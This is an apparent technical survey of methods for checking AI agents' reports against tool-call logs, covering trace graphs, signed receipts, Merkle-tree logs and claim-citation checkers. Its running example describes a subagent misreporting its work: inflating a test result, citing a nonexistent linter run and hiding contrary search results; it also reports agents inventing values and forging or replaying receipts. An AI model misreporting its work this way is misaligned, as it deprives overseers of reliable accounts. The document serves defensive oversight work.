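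LEDGER collects those records through hooks at six events: the start of a session, a new user prompt, the moments before and after a tool call, a permission request, and the end of a turn. At each event, a script logs the data it receives and, if a transcript is available, refreshes a copy of it, which the system otherwise leaves unchanged. Kim and colleagues treat the transcript, not the hook log, as authoritative when reconstructing a session, because hooks may not intercept every tool pathway. That limitation is consistent with the gaps OpenAI documents.

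An ordinary program then sorts the lines of the transcript into Trace Records, such as messages, tool calls and results, and links each one to its original line. It also notes any lines that are missing or that it does not recognise. If a Codex update changed the transcript format, a reviewer could spot the problem from these notes. A program that skipped unfamiliar lines would instead produce a shorter log that still looked complete.

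LEDGER builds two layers above the Trace Records. An Evidence Node is either one unit of work, such as a command and its output, or an object a reviewer can open, such as a file or a plot. A Workflow Node groups several Evidence Nodes into a phase, and each phase belongs to one of six categories: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim. Six types of link, called edges, connect the nodes. The examples in the table apply them to the payments audit.

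| Edge | Meaning | Example from the payments audit |
|---|---|---|
| `frames` | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | The brief frames the test run |
| `uses` | An action takes something as input | c2 uses files 1–5 |
| `produces` | An action creates or changes something | c6 produces a new version of file 7 |
| `informs` | A result shapes a later step | The file list from c1 informs the reading in c2 |
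| `checked_by` | A later step checks a change or result | None for c6, because no test followed the edit |
| `supports` | Evidence justifies a claim or decision | The file list from c1 supports the statement that there are 12 files |

A reviewer can start from a claim, follow the `supports` edges back to the work behind it, and open the original records. The missing `checked_by` edge after c6 would also be a useful warning. But none of LEDGER's six edge types is for evidence that contradicts a claim, so the graph can't show that call c4, which found two lines containing `legacy_key`, counts against the report that nothing uses it.

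The two layers and the edges also deserve less trust than the records below them. A program extracts the Trace Records by fixed rules, so the same transcript always gives the same result. A language model then groups the records, labels the phase each group represents and chooses the edges that connect them. It also identifies the files involved by reading the text of commands and outputs, so it could miss a module that Python loaded in the background. A `supports` edge therefore means that the model classified some evidence as justifying a claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they present the graph as an aid to review. The interface also shows the logs of the model that built the graph, which helps a reviewer distinguish the working agent's mistakes from errors in the tracing.

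The evidence for LEDGER consists of two case studies, both with GPT-5.5 in Codex. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked that failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot behind the final report.

In the other case, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. The agent looked into how similar functions handle missing points only after the first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. The agent's closing message reported one passing run, but the trace showed which test covered which behaviour.

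These cases show that a reviewer can follow a claim back to the work behind it. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers find more false claims with the graph, how often its edges are wrong, or whether the same session produces the same graph twice, which they leave to future work. The cases also do not test delegation. The six events do not include those Codex provides for the start and end of a subagent, so a developer using LEDGER on an orchestrator's run would probably have to add them and collect each subagent's transcript.

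## What signed receipts add to a plain log

A subagent can't change a log in a folder it can't write to. Other people and programs may still have access to the log, and a reader who receives a copy can't tell whether anyone has edited it. A signed receipt includes a code that its issuer computed with a secret key, so a checker can detect a change to any part of the receipt that the code covers. The level of protection depends on who holds the key.

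### Hashes, keys and trees

A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a fixed-length fingerprint of its input, called a hash and usually written as 64 characters. Changing one character of a test's output changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A receipt can therefore identify a long output by its hash instead of containing it.

To get matching hashes, everyone has to hash exactly the same bytes. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), which proposes a receipt format, gives the example of the word "hello". It is five bytes as plain text but seven in JSON, a common data format that adds quotation marks, and the two versions have unrelated hashes. Receipt formats avoid such mismatches by prescribing a canonical form, for instance with field names in sorted order. Hashing does not keep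 a guessable value private, since anyone can hash a guess and compare the result.

A hash alone does not protect a log, because someone who changes an output can simply compute a new hash. A keyed authentication code prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. Krawczyk and colleagues (1997), in *HMAC*, describe the usual method, intended for two parties that share a key. For a key K and a message m, it computes:

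HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and ⊕ combines the key K, padded to a set length, with one of two fixed strings, ipad and opad. The outer hash prevents an attack that works on the simpler code H(K ‖ m). With SHA-256, someone who saw only that code could add data to the end of m and compute a valid code for the longer message without knowing K.

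A program checks an HMAC by recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. With public-key signatures, the signer signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify a signature but not to create one. The receipt systems below that use public keys sign with a method called Ed25519.

A signature on each receipt doesn't show whether any receipts are missing. A Merkle tree helps by combining many receipts into a single hash, called the root. For the six calls in the payments audit, a program would hash each receipt to get h1 to h6, then hash these in pairs:

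root = H(H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)), H(h5, h6))

If anyone changes or removes a receipt, the root changes. To prove that c5 is in the tree, the log's keeper supplies h6 and the combined hash of the first four receipts. A checker who has c5 can then recompute the root and compare it with a trusted copy. In a tree of 200 receipts, each proof needs at most eight such hashes.

### Building a receipt for c5

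*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system whose runtime issues a receipt for every tool call. For c5, the test run in the payments audit, the runtime would run the tests and hash the command and the output. Each kind of tool has its own adapter, a small program that extracts a result count and other key facts from the tool's output. In this invented example, the adapter for test runs counts tests.

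| Field | Value for c5 | In the HMAC formula? |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | c5 (NabaOS uses a longer unique ID) | Yes |
| `tool_name` | shell | Yes |
| `input_hash` | SHA-256 of the test command and its folder, in canonical JSON | Yes |
| `output_hash` | SHA-256 of everything the tests printed | Yes |
| `result_count` | 51 | No |
| `facts` | 48 passed, 3 skipped | No |
| `timestamp_ms` | The time of the call, in milliseconds | Yes |
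| `duration_ms` | 75,000 | No |

The runtime completes the receipt by computing a signature with its secret key. Basu calls this value a signature, although it is an HMAC:

`signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)`

The runtime stores the receipt and gives the model the test output and the receipt's ID. The model never receives the signing key, so it cannot write a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

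Basu writes that changing the result count invalidates the signature, but the published formula includes neither the count nor the extracted facts. If someone with access to the stored receipts changed the facts for c5 to "51 passed, 0 skipped", the HMAC would still be valid, and a checker that compared the report with those facts would accept the false claim that all 51 tests passed.

The output hash offers a way to close this gap, provided the log has kept the raw output. A checker should:

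1. Recompute the HMAC from the five covered fields and compare it with the signature.
2. Hash the logged command and raw output, and compare the results with `input_hash` and `output_hash`.
3. Run the adapter on the raw output again to obtain the count and facts, ignoring the stored values.
4. Compare the report with the recomputed values.

If the raw output is gone, the checker cannot recover it from its hash, and the count and facts are unprotected. A developer could protect both fields by adding them to the signed message. ZeroClaw, an agent runtime, has adopted Basu's idea, and its *Tool Receipts* documentation gives a formula that covers the tool name, arguments, full result and time. This protects any count a checker takes from the result, but the checker still needs the result to recompute the HMAC.

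The XAIP draft lists every signed field and tells checkers to treat any unknown field as unauthenticated. It also signs the field names along with their values. If a program instead joined only the values, with nothing between them, a tool called `read` with the argument `file1` would produce the same message as a tool called `readfile` with the argument `1`.

NabaOS's format also has no fields for the run, the agent or the version of the files tested, so the receipt for c5 would not show that c6 had made the result out of date. A developer who wants to protect those details has to add them to the signed message.

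### Who holds the key

In NabaOS, the runtime signs receipts and checks them with the same key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a design in which a separate program between the agent and its tools signs each receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the outside service that receives a call signs the receipt for it. In all three designs, someone can still forge a receipt, omit one, or replay an old one as evidence of new work.

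| Signer | Who could forge a receipt? | Who could omit one? | Who could replay one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime with a shared key (NabaOS) | Anyone with the key, including anyone able to check receipts | The runtime's operator, or anyone who can delete stored receipts | Anyone who can present an old receipt, unless the checker ties it to the current run |
| Separate program with a private key and a tree (Epistemic Guard) | The program's operator, or someone who steals the key | The operator, or an agent that can act without going through the program | The key holder, by signing an old result as a new call |
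| Service that received the call (Sello) | The service, or someone who steals its key | An agent that avoids participating services, a service that issues no receipt, or a log operator that withholds one | The service, by signing an old event again |

#### A runtime with a shared key

A shared key protects against a subagent that invents a receipt in its report, as long as the subagent cannot read the key. A subagent that can run shell commands may be able to find a key stored in a file or an environment variable. ZeroClaw generates a new key each time it starts and keeps it only in memory, but restarting the program then makes every earlier receipt impossible to verify, which is a serious limitation for an audit carried out weeks later.

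Figuera objects that the operator controls the runtime, so the runtime's receipts offer no defence if the operator is compromised. This is correct, but it matters only to someone who distrusts the operator. If a company runs its own agents and wants to catch their mistakes, the operator is doing the checking.

Missing receipts are a problem even when the key is safe. Basu lists completeness as a property of the design because the runtime issues exactly one receipt per call, but the HMACs do not enforce this, since each covers only its own receipt. If someone deleted the receipt for c4, which found two lines containing `legacy_key`, the other five would still be valid, and the clearest evidence against the report's claim that nothing uses the setting would be gone.

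A subagent could also cite a genuine receipt from another agent's work. According to ZeroClaw's code documentation, the program passes its receipt generator to delegated agents, so their calls also get receipts. But every conversation and subagent in the same process uses the same key. If another subagent had run the tests earlier, the payments subagent could cite the receipt from that run, and the HMAC would be valid. Only the agent ID in the log would show that the receipt came from a different subagent.

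#### A separate program with a private key

Epistemic Guard moves the signing key out of the agent's process. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A proxy starts each tool server, forwards the agent's requests to it and signs a receipt for each response. Before starting a server, the proxy removes the key from the settings that the server inherits. If the key is in a file, other programs under the same user account could read it, so Maxwell advises running the proxy under a separate account or in a container.

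Each receipt contains the call ID, tool name, arguments, a hash of the output, the time and an optional session ID. It also records whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, so a reader can distinguish a call that the server rejected before running from one that ran and failed, and neither can support a claim that the work is complete.

The proxy adds every receipt to a Merkle tree and a chained log. Each log entry has a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry and the tree's current root, all covered by another signature. If someone removed c4 from the middle, the next entry would contain the hash of a missing entry. Removing c6 from the end would leave a shorter but consistent log, so a checker also needs a recent root or entry count saved somewhere else. Without that, whoever holds the private key could rebuild the entire log undetected.

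In Maxwell's tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and verified all 200 proofs that a receipt was in the tree. It also rejected attempts to replay a receipt in another session and to reorder log entries. Another test sent 40 calls to real tool servers, some of which returned errors or crashed, and all 40 receipts passed verification. These results show that the checks work against someone without the key. The tests did not cover an operator who signs a false receipt or a tool server that returns a false result. Maxwell acknowledges that a server can report success when nothing happened, which produces a false receipt with a valid signature.

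A bigger practical problem is that an agent may have tools that bypass the proxy. Coding agents usually have a built-in shell, and a test run like c5 would go through it, so the proxy would issue no receipt for c5 even though the tests had run. Maxwell's guarantee that every call passes through the proxy holds only if the agent has no direct shell or built-in web access. The version Maxwell describes also handles only local tool servers, so a remote server needs a local bridge or a recorder inside the agent's process.

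#### The service that received the call

Sello keeps the signing key away from both the agent and its operator. When an agent calls a participating service, it presents an authorization token that includes the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The service carries out or refuses the request and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the status and the time. It then encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log. The log is a public Merkle tree, and independent witnesses also sign its roots. The owner later uses the token to look up the receipts.

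The cryptography takes little time. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one, not counting the time to send it to a public log. Receipts can also build on an existing standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which defines a general architecture for publishing signed statements. Sello uses the signature format of the working group behind that standard. Figuera found no draft from the group applying the architecture to agents' tool calls.

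A compromised operator cannot forge a Sello receipt, but the service can, and so can anyone who steals the service's key, at least until the service revokes it. The thief could backdate a receipt to before the theft, so Sello uses the time the log received the receipt to decide whether it came before the revocation.

To catch replays, the owner treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service and token and have the same action, hashes and time to the second. A dishonest service can avoid this rule by giving the copy a new time. The rule can also merge the receipts for two genuine, identical calls made in the same second, so there may be fewer distinct receipts than calls.

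Even a public log does not show that the owner has every receipt. Figuera gives the example of an operator that returns only ten of twenty matching receipts. All ten pass every cryptographic check, because a proof that one receipt is in the tree does not cover the ones held back. An owner can download the whole log and search it, or require services to publish in several independent logs and query them all. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a given size of the tree. The first version of Sello does not solve this problem.

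Sello also depends on services choosing to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Even if it were widely adopted, Sello would add nothing to the payments audit, because all six calls ran on the local machine. It would suit work like the file-copying runs described earlier, although a receipt could have recorded success for the calls that the service accepted without changing anything.

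### A subagent's signature on its own report

If a subagent signed its report with its own private key, the orchestrator could confirm that the report came from the holder of that key and that nobody had changed it on the way. This would be useful if other agents relayed the report or if someone might impersonate the subagent. But the subagent could sign "All 51 tests pass" when 48 passed and 3 were skipped, so a valid signature wouldn't show that the report was true.

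The same applies if the subagent signs a list of its tool calls. In the XAIP format, the agent that made the call signs the receipt. The XAIP draft calls a receipt with no other signature "the Executor's claim alone" and recommends a second signature from the caller, which would be the orchestrator in a multi-agent system.

That second signature is also limited evidence that the tests ran, because the orchestrator did not see them run. The orchestrator can confirm that it delegated the task and that the task's hash matches the brief. According to the draft, two signatures are not two independent observers if the same process or operator controls both keys. An orchestrator and its subagents often run in the same program, so countersigning would mostly confirm the assignment.

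Some model providers already sign parts of a model's output. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and tool call requests for Gemini 3. The provider can check that a block returned to it in a later request is genuine and unchanged. *Beyond Training* notes that third parties cannot use these signatures to verify where the output came from. A signed tool call request also does not show that the runtime carried out the call, or what the tool returned.

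### The case for zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A provider could use one to show that a particular language model produced a particular output from a particular input, while keeping the model's parameters secret. Basu discusses two such systems, zkLLM and zkAgent.

These proofs would protect a customer against a provider substituting a cheaper model, or against someone interfering with the model's computation. They also require less trust than an HMAC, since the verifier does not have to rely on the operator's word or share a secret key. These advantages matter to a company using a subagent that someone else runs.

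Basu's first objection is that the proofs are slow, reporting that zkAgent takes minutes to produce one for each query and that zkLLM is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. By comparison, checking a response in NabaOS adds less than 15 milliseconds. Faster proof methods could narrow that gap.

The more lasting objection is that these proofs don't establish whether a report is true. In the payments audit, the model received the output "48 passed, 3 skipped" and wrote that all 51 tests pass. A zero-knowledge proof could show that this model, given this text, wrote that sentence. The proof would be valid even though the sentence is false, because a model can make a mistake while every step of its computation runs correctly.

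A receipt supplies evidence about the call, but a checker still has to compare the claim with the output. Receipts therefore can't prove on their own that "claims are grounded", although Basu's comparison credits them with this. Basu's evaluation measures the whole system, including the checking step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of signing.

The two methods can work together, as Basu acknowledges. A receipt could show what the tests returned, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the model had that result in its input when it wrote the report. An investigator could then tell whether the model misreported the result or the runtime gave it the wrong text. A developer who controls the runtime can find this out with far less work from an ordinary log of the model's input.

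### When a plain log is enough

A plain log written by the runtime would expose a false claim to have run a tool. ZeroClaw's documentation describes such claims as undetectable without receipts, but that is true only if the conversation with the model is the only evidence. In the payments report, the subagent cites c9 for a clean linter result. The runtime recorded six calls, none of them c9, so the citation is invalid whether or not the entries are signed. The log also shows the skipped tests in c5 and the two lines that c4 found.

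A plain log is enough when one team runs the orchestrator, the runtime and the checker, and the checker reads the log directly from a store that the subagent cannot change. Signing would guard against someone editing the store, but an administrator who can edit it often has access to the key too, and could sign the altered entries. A team in this position will usually gain more from recording full outputs, agent IDs and file versions than from signing an incomplete log.

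Signatures are useful when the record passes through parties the checker does not trust. If a subagent copies receipts into its report, or another agent relays them, an HMAC lets the runtime detect a forged or altered one. If a customer or outside auditor must verify the record, a public-key signature is better because they can check it without being able to forge receipts. If they also distrust the company running the agents, the signature has to come from a party independent of that company, such as the service that received the call.

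A team that trusts its runtime but worries about later edits can use a simpler safeguard. At the end of each run, the runtime can hash the whole log and send the hash to a system that the log's administrators do not control. Anyone who later receives the log can hash it again and compare the two values, which would reveal a changed, missing or added entry without a signature on every call.

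## Matching cited claims to recorded calls

Once a trustworthy log exists, an ordinary program can check much of a subagent's report by looking up each cited call and comparing it with the claim. The program can only compare claims it can parse, so the orchestrator should specify the report's format in the brief.

### A report format that a program can check

Each claim in a subagent's report should have its own line, with a type, the ID of the tool call that supports it and any exact values it states. A subagent can only cite IDs it has seen, so the runtime has to include the call's ID with each tool output. Four types cover most claims.

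| Type | Example | Call to cite | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 48 tests passed | The test run | The call happened and returned that value |
| Inference | The module is safe to release | The calls that supplied the premises | The premises are in the record |
| Absence | Nothing uses `legacy_key` | The search | The search returned nothing |
| Outside source | The payment provider has retired the old setting | The call that fetched the provider's page | The agent fetched the page |

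These types are adapted from NabaOS, the receipt system described earlier. Basu classifies claims by how the agent could know them, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. NabaOS has separate categories for comparisons and for claims without evidence. The simpler format here treats comparisons as inferences and gives claims without evidence an empty call ID.

NabaOS instructs the model to tag each factual claim with its type and receipt. A separate program looks up the receipts, applies the check for each type and shows the user one of five trust levels, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded". Some of these checks are weak. If the model infers from Alice's emails that she seems stressed, the program confirms only that the emails exist.

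The subagent chooses each claim's type, so the types need checking too. Basu acknowledges that a dishonest model could label every claim as direct tool output. A subagent could also label "all 51 tests pass" as an inference, so that the claim gets a weaker check. A checker should compare every stated number with the cited output, whatever the claim's type.

A stricter format can require different references for different kinds of claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes SAURON, a system for grading agents' work. One model investigates the work and proposes claims about it, and a separate verifier checks each claim against its source. SAURON has twelve types of evidence, and a claim about the order of events must cite exactly two events. Under this rule, the payments subagent would have to cite c5 and c6 to claim "I ran the tests after my last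 edit", and a program would find that the tests came first.

A citation can also identify the relevant part of a long output. Yu, Jia and colleagues (*TRACER*, 2026) built a system for agents that answer questions about images. For every sentence of its answer, the model writes a record naming the tool call, the piece of evidence and one of three relations: quotation, compression or inference. A program can check a quotation from text by searching the output for it, but deciding whether a compression or an inference is fair takes judgement.

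Models do not always follow these formats. Basu reports that Claude included the required tags in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88%, and open-weight models in 85%, though newer models may do better. NabaOS treats a response without tags as entirely ungrounded, which is cautious but gives any true claims in it the same label as false ones.

Training can improve citations. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples with citations, and it scored 77.5% on their measure of traceability. They then used reinforcement learning that gave no reward to answers with any invalid citation, which raised the score to 93.6%. A developer who can't retrain the model can have a program return any report with missing fields to the subagent, though the subagent may still fill them in wrongly.

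### From a citation to an outcome

The pseudocode below checks one claim and returns one of four outcomes.

```
check(claim, log):
    if claim has no call ID:                            return NOT_CHECKABLE
    call = log.find(claim.call_id)
    if there is no such call:
        if the log could have missed it:                return NOT_CHECKABLE
        else:                                           return NO_RECORD
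    if call has another run ID or agent ID:             return NO_RECORD
    if call ran before the brief or after the report:   return NO_RECORD
    if an earlier claim used call for another action:   return NO_RECORD
    if call's tool or arguments do not fit the claim:   return NO_RECORD
    if claim or output lacks a value to compare:        return NOT_CHECKABLE
    if the values differ:                               return CONTRADICTED
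    if claim is about the files as they are now,
       and they have changed since call:                return NOT_CHECKABLE
    return MATCHED
```

"No record" means that the cited call does not exist or is the wrong call for the claim, and it counts against the report. "Not checkable" means only that the checker can't settle the claim from the log. Without a "not checkable" outcome, a checker would have had to guess about the one claim in seven that Yang and colleagues could not resolve from the records.

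The ID lookup works best with long random IDs, which NabaOS uses, because an agent that invents one will almost certainly cite a call that doesn't exist. Short sequential IDs such as "c5" are easier to read, but an agent that guesses "c3" will cite a real call, and only the later checks can show that it is the wrong one.

Matching the run and agent IDs prevents a subagent from taking credit for another agent's work. The time check is still needed because an orchestrator can resume an old subagent with its full history. If the new brief asks for a fresh test run, a call made before that brief does not satisfy it.

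The rule on reuse applies only to claimed actions. One test run can support both "48 tests passed" and "3 tests were skipped", but not both "I ran the tests before the edit" and "I ran them again after the edit", because those describe two separate runs. In the second case, the pseudocode matches the call to the first claim and returns "no record" for the other, though a reviewer may have to work out which run took place.

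The program needs rules written in advance to decide whether a call fits a claim. A claim about the linter must cite a command that runs the linter, and a claim about all the tests must cite a command that doesn't restrict which tests run. If the cited call doesn't fit, the outcome is "no record" rather than "contradicted", because the subagent may have done the work in another call and cited the wrong one.

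One simple rule in the checker from *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) requires every number in a claim to appear in the cited text. If the output contained only "48 passed, 3 skipped", the rule would reject the claim "51 tests passed" but accept "3 passed, 48 skipped", since both numbers appear. A safer program extracts named values from the output and compares the claimed number of passed tests with the recorded number of passed tests.

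A successful lookup should verify only what it tested. In SAURON, a mechanical check settles a claim only if the claim states exactly what the program checked, and any other claim goes to a model. For example, finding c5 in the log verifies "I ran the tests" but not "the tests pass". SAURON also gives a reason when it rejects a claim, which helps a reviewer tell a mistyped ID from a call by another agent.

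There is little evidence that a program checks exact claims more accurately than a strong model. When Sanayei and colleagues sent these claims to a model instead, SAURON's overall accuracy did not change and its cost rose by only 1%. But exact claims were rare, so the test could easily have missed a difference. A program still has the advantage of giving the same answer every time.

### Two claims from the payments audit

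The payments report cites calls for only two of its five claims. The table shows each check on those two claims, using the invented log entry for c5 from earlier.

| Check | "All 51 tests pass [c5]" | "The linter is clean [c9]" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call exist? | Yes | No, the log contains only c1 to c6 |
| Right run and agent? | Yes, release run 12 and the audit subagent | |
| Right time? | Yes, it ended at 14:03:25, before the report | |
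| Used for another action? | No | |
| Right tool and arguments? | Yes, the shell ran the full test command | |
| Same values? | No, the claim gives 51 passed and the record gives 48 passed and 3 skipped | |
| Outcome | **Contradicted** | **No record** |

The claim about the tests gives the number 51, which is also the total number of results in the example receipt for c5. A program that checked the claim only against this total would wrongly accept it. The program would find the error by comparing the claim with the number of tests that passed.

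If the subagent corrected its claim to "48 tests passed and 3 were skipped [c5]", the program would return "matched", because the claim accurately describes that run. It would return "not checkable" for "The module passes 48 tests [c5]", because the later edit in c6 made that result out of date.

Before returning a result for c9, the program should check for a linter run under another ID, in case the subagent mistyped the citation. None of the six recorded calls ran the linter, so the orchestrator still has no evidence of whether the linter would report any problems.

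### Replayed and reused evidence

*How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?*, a practitioner's account on wshoffner.dev, describes a simple defence against replayed evidence. The practitioner asked 78 agents to find and call a formatting service on a company's website. The service attached an HMAC, computed from the response and the time, to every successful result. Anyone could check an HMAC on the service's public verification page without the secret key.

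For each claimed success, the practitioner checked that:

1. the HMAC was valid;
2. the time fell within that round of the experiment;
3. no other trial had used the same HMAC.

The time check caught old results, and the uniqueness check stopped several agents from claiming the same success. 53 successes passed all three checks. The practitioner found fewer invented successes than expected, because most agents that failed admitted it.

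One agent reported success but listed only one request, although the task needed at least two, one to find the service and one to call it. Its HMAC showed that the call had worked, so the agent had succeeded even though its list of requests was incomplete. A checker should therefore judge each claim separately instead of rejecting a whole report because of one false detail.

Failed attempts had no HMAC, and the practitioner did not check them. But in a round where the service had an unusual address, five of eight agents falsely reported that the site had no such service, and no receipt could have exposed the error. The account is one person's unreviewed description of a day's work on their own company's site, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how often agents make false claims.

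Replay can also happen after a run, if someone attaches a genuine citation to a different claim. Hu and colleagues tested their defence against this by taking valid receipts and changing one link at a time, for example swapping in a receipt from another run. They compared several ways of storing the evidence, and the table gives the share of substitutions each one detected.

| What the system stores | Citation moved to another claim | Evidence replaced | Receipt from another run |
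|---|---|---|---|
| Citations only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% |
| Execution log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| Both, stored separately | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Both, with a shared run ID | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| One code covering claim, evidence and log | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% |

Adding a run ID is easy and catches most receipts from other runs, but it does little to stop someone from moving a citation within the same run. For that, Hu and colleagues record exactly where each claim appears in the agent's answer. They then compute a single hash:

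joint code = H(label ‖ log hash ‖ claim hash ‖ position ‖ evidence hash ‖ run hash)

Here H is SHA-256, the label identifies the receipt format, and the run hash covers details of the run and its source documents. To verify a receipt, the program extracts the text at the recorded position, checks that it is the same claim, and recomputes the code. If anyone has moved the citation to a different sentence, the claim hash or the position will no longer match. This method detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions across all ten kinds tested.

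The method protects an existing link, even if it was wrong from the start. If the subagent itself cites c5 for a claim about the linter, the joint code will preserve that mistake. In another test, Hu and colleagues used 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and cited passages. A checker that tested only whether the receipt was valid accepted about 94% of the unsupported claims.

### Uncited claims and unreported calls

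Three of the five claims in the payments report have no citation. The orchestrator should first send the report back and ask for the missing call IDs, since the subagent may have left them out. SAURON similarly returns each rejected claim with a reason so that the investigating model can revise it, and it keeps the rejected version. Keeping rejected versions is a useful precaution with subagents too, because a subagent that knows why a claim failed may look for a citation that passes instead of correcting the claim.

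If the subagent cites no call, the program can search the log itself. It should then record that it chose the evidence, because the subagent may have based its claim on a different call. For "Nothing uses `legacy_key`", the program would find c4, a search that returned two lines. That result counts against the claim, although a person or a model should read the lines in case they are only comments. For "All 12 files read", it would find c2 and c3, which cover nine files. Claims like these, about a whole set of files, need the additional checks described in the next section.

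"The module is safe to release" is an inference, so the subagent should cite the calls that support it. Two of its likely premises, the test result and the linter result, have failed their checks. The orchestrator should treat the conclusion as unsupported until the subagent replaces those two results.

An uncited claim may still be true. In Basu's benchmark, 71.2% of the claims that NabaOS labelled ungrounded were correct. Requiring a citation for every sentence can lead an agent to add irrelevant citations. Yu and colleagues filtered their training examples by removing each cited piece of evidence and evaluating the answer again. If the answer and its citations stayed the same, they discarded the example, because the citation might have been unnecessary. After applying this and other filters, they kept 14,183 of 23,655 examples.

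The program should also look in the opposite direction, from the log to the report. TRACER measures how many calls the answer uses:

citation ratio = calls with at least one valid citation / all calls

The payments subagent made six calls and cited only one of them, in support of a false claim, so its ratio is 0/6. A low ratio alone does not show that a report is misleading, since even honest reports leave out most of the calls behind them. TRACER also uses the ratio as a training reward, to discourage unnecessary calls. For work like the payments audit, this could wrongly discourage a second test run.

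It is more useful to flag particular kinds of unreported call:

- **Changes:** edits, deletions and messages sent, such as the edit in c6.
- **Failures:** commands that returned an error or that the runtime blocked.
- **Conflicting results:** outputs that count against a claim, such as the two lines from c4.
- **Repeated checks:** other runs of a test when the report cites only the one that passed.

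The orchestrator can also decide in advance which results the report must include. For the payments audit, the format could require a line for each task in the brief, with "not done" as an acceptable answer. The subagent would then have to say something false to hide the missing linter run, instead of leaving the linter out of the report.

### DREAMS: citing every number in a simulation

DREAMS, a University of Michigan system that runs materials simulations, applies several of these rules to a chain of calculations, where an invented number at one step can spoil every result that depends on it. *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists five recurring failures in an early version. The table pairs each failure with the check that seems most likely to catch it.

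| Failure | What the agent did | Most relevant check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented final result | Reported a number that no tool produced | Every reported number must cite a tool result |
| Invented input | Made up a value for a later step | Important settings must cite an earlier result with the same value |
| Self-computed number | Worked out a result without using a tool | Calculation tools require a quotation from the output |
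| Overridden tool | Reported success after a tool returned failure | The reported value must equal the stored one |
| Stale result | Reused a value that was no longer valid | A judge reviews whether the source suits the current step |

Each tool result in DREAMS has a reference ID, which only a tool call can create. The stored result includes the value, the tool's name and arguments, and references to the earlier results it came from. A reviewer can follow these references from a reported number back to the first inputs. Before each call, the agent must also record which study the call belongs to and why it chose each setting. The tools do not run without these fields, so the requirement is enforced more strictly than it would be by a prompt.

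For the most important settings, a program checks that the cited result exists and that its value matches the setting. According to the University of Michigan page, an agent cannot fabricate a reference that passes both checks. However, an agent can still cite a real result from the wrong calculation if the values happen to be equal. DREAMS therefore uses a language model to judge whether each source makes sense. The model should reject, for example, a setting that cites a test of a different setting.

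The team tested this judge with five models on 145 cases. Of these, 62 were legitimate and 83 contained a convincing fake, such as an invented number that the agent had passed through a calculator to make it look like a tool result. Claude Fable 5 approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved only 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate cases, so reviewers would waste more time on false alarms.

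These error rates are probably too low, because the team used the same cases to adjust the judge's instructions. The team describes the checking system as work in progress and has not yet published a paper on it. In the one run for which the team gives figures, the judge used only about 10% of all tokens.

### How well NabaOS finds false claims

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an error that Basu had inserted, 200 for each of six error types.

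| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as direct output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. The best alternative in the comparison, a classifier based on features of the response, detected 68% and wrongly flagged 10%.

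The overall rate of 91% does not match the table. The six types are equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of their rates, which is 87.2%. Basu's rates for the four languages average 90.8%, although they cover the same 1,200 responses. With 200 examples of each type, every rate in the table should also be a multiple of 0.5%, but none is. The rates may be averages over several runs, but that would not explain why the two breakdowns disagree. The paper does not explain the difference, so 87% is the safer estimate.

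Even with a 4% false alarm rate, more than a quarter of NabaOS's warnings could be false. If 100 of every 1,000 reports contained errors of these kinds, NabaOS would flag 91 of those reports at its headline rates, along with 36 of the 900 accurate ones.

NabaOS missed about 6% of the fabricated tool calls, which is surprising because Basu describes their detection as deterministic. Basu created these errors by inserting a call ID that did not exist, and looking up such an ID should fail every time. The program probably never looked up the missed IDs because it had failed to extract the claim or its citation from the response. This is a guess, since Basu does not analyse the misses.

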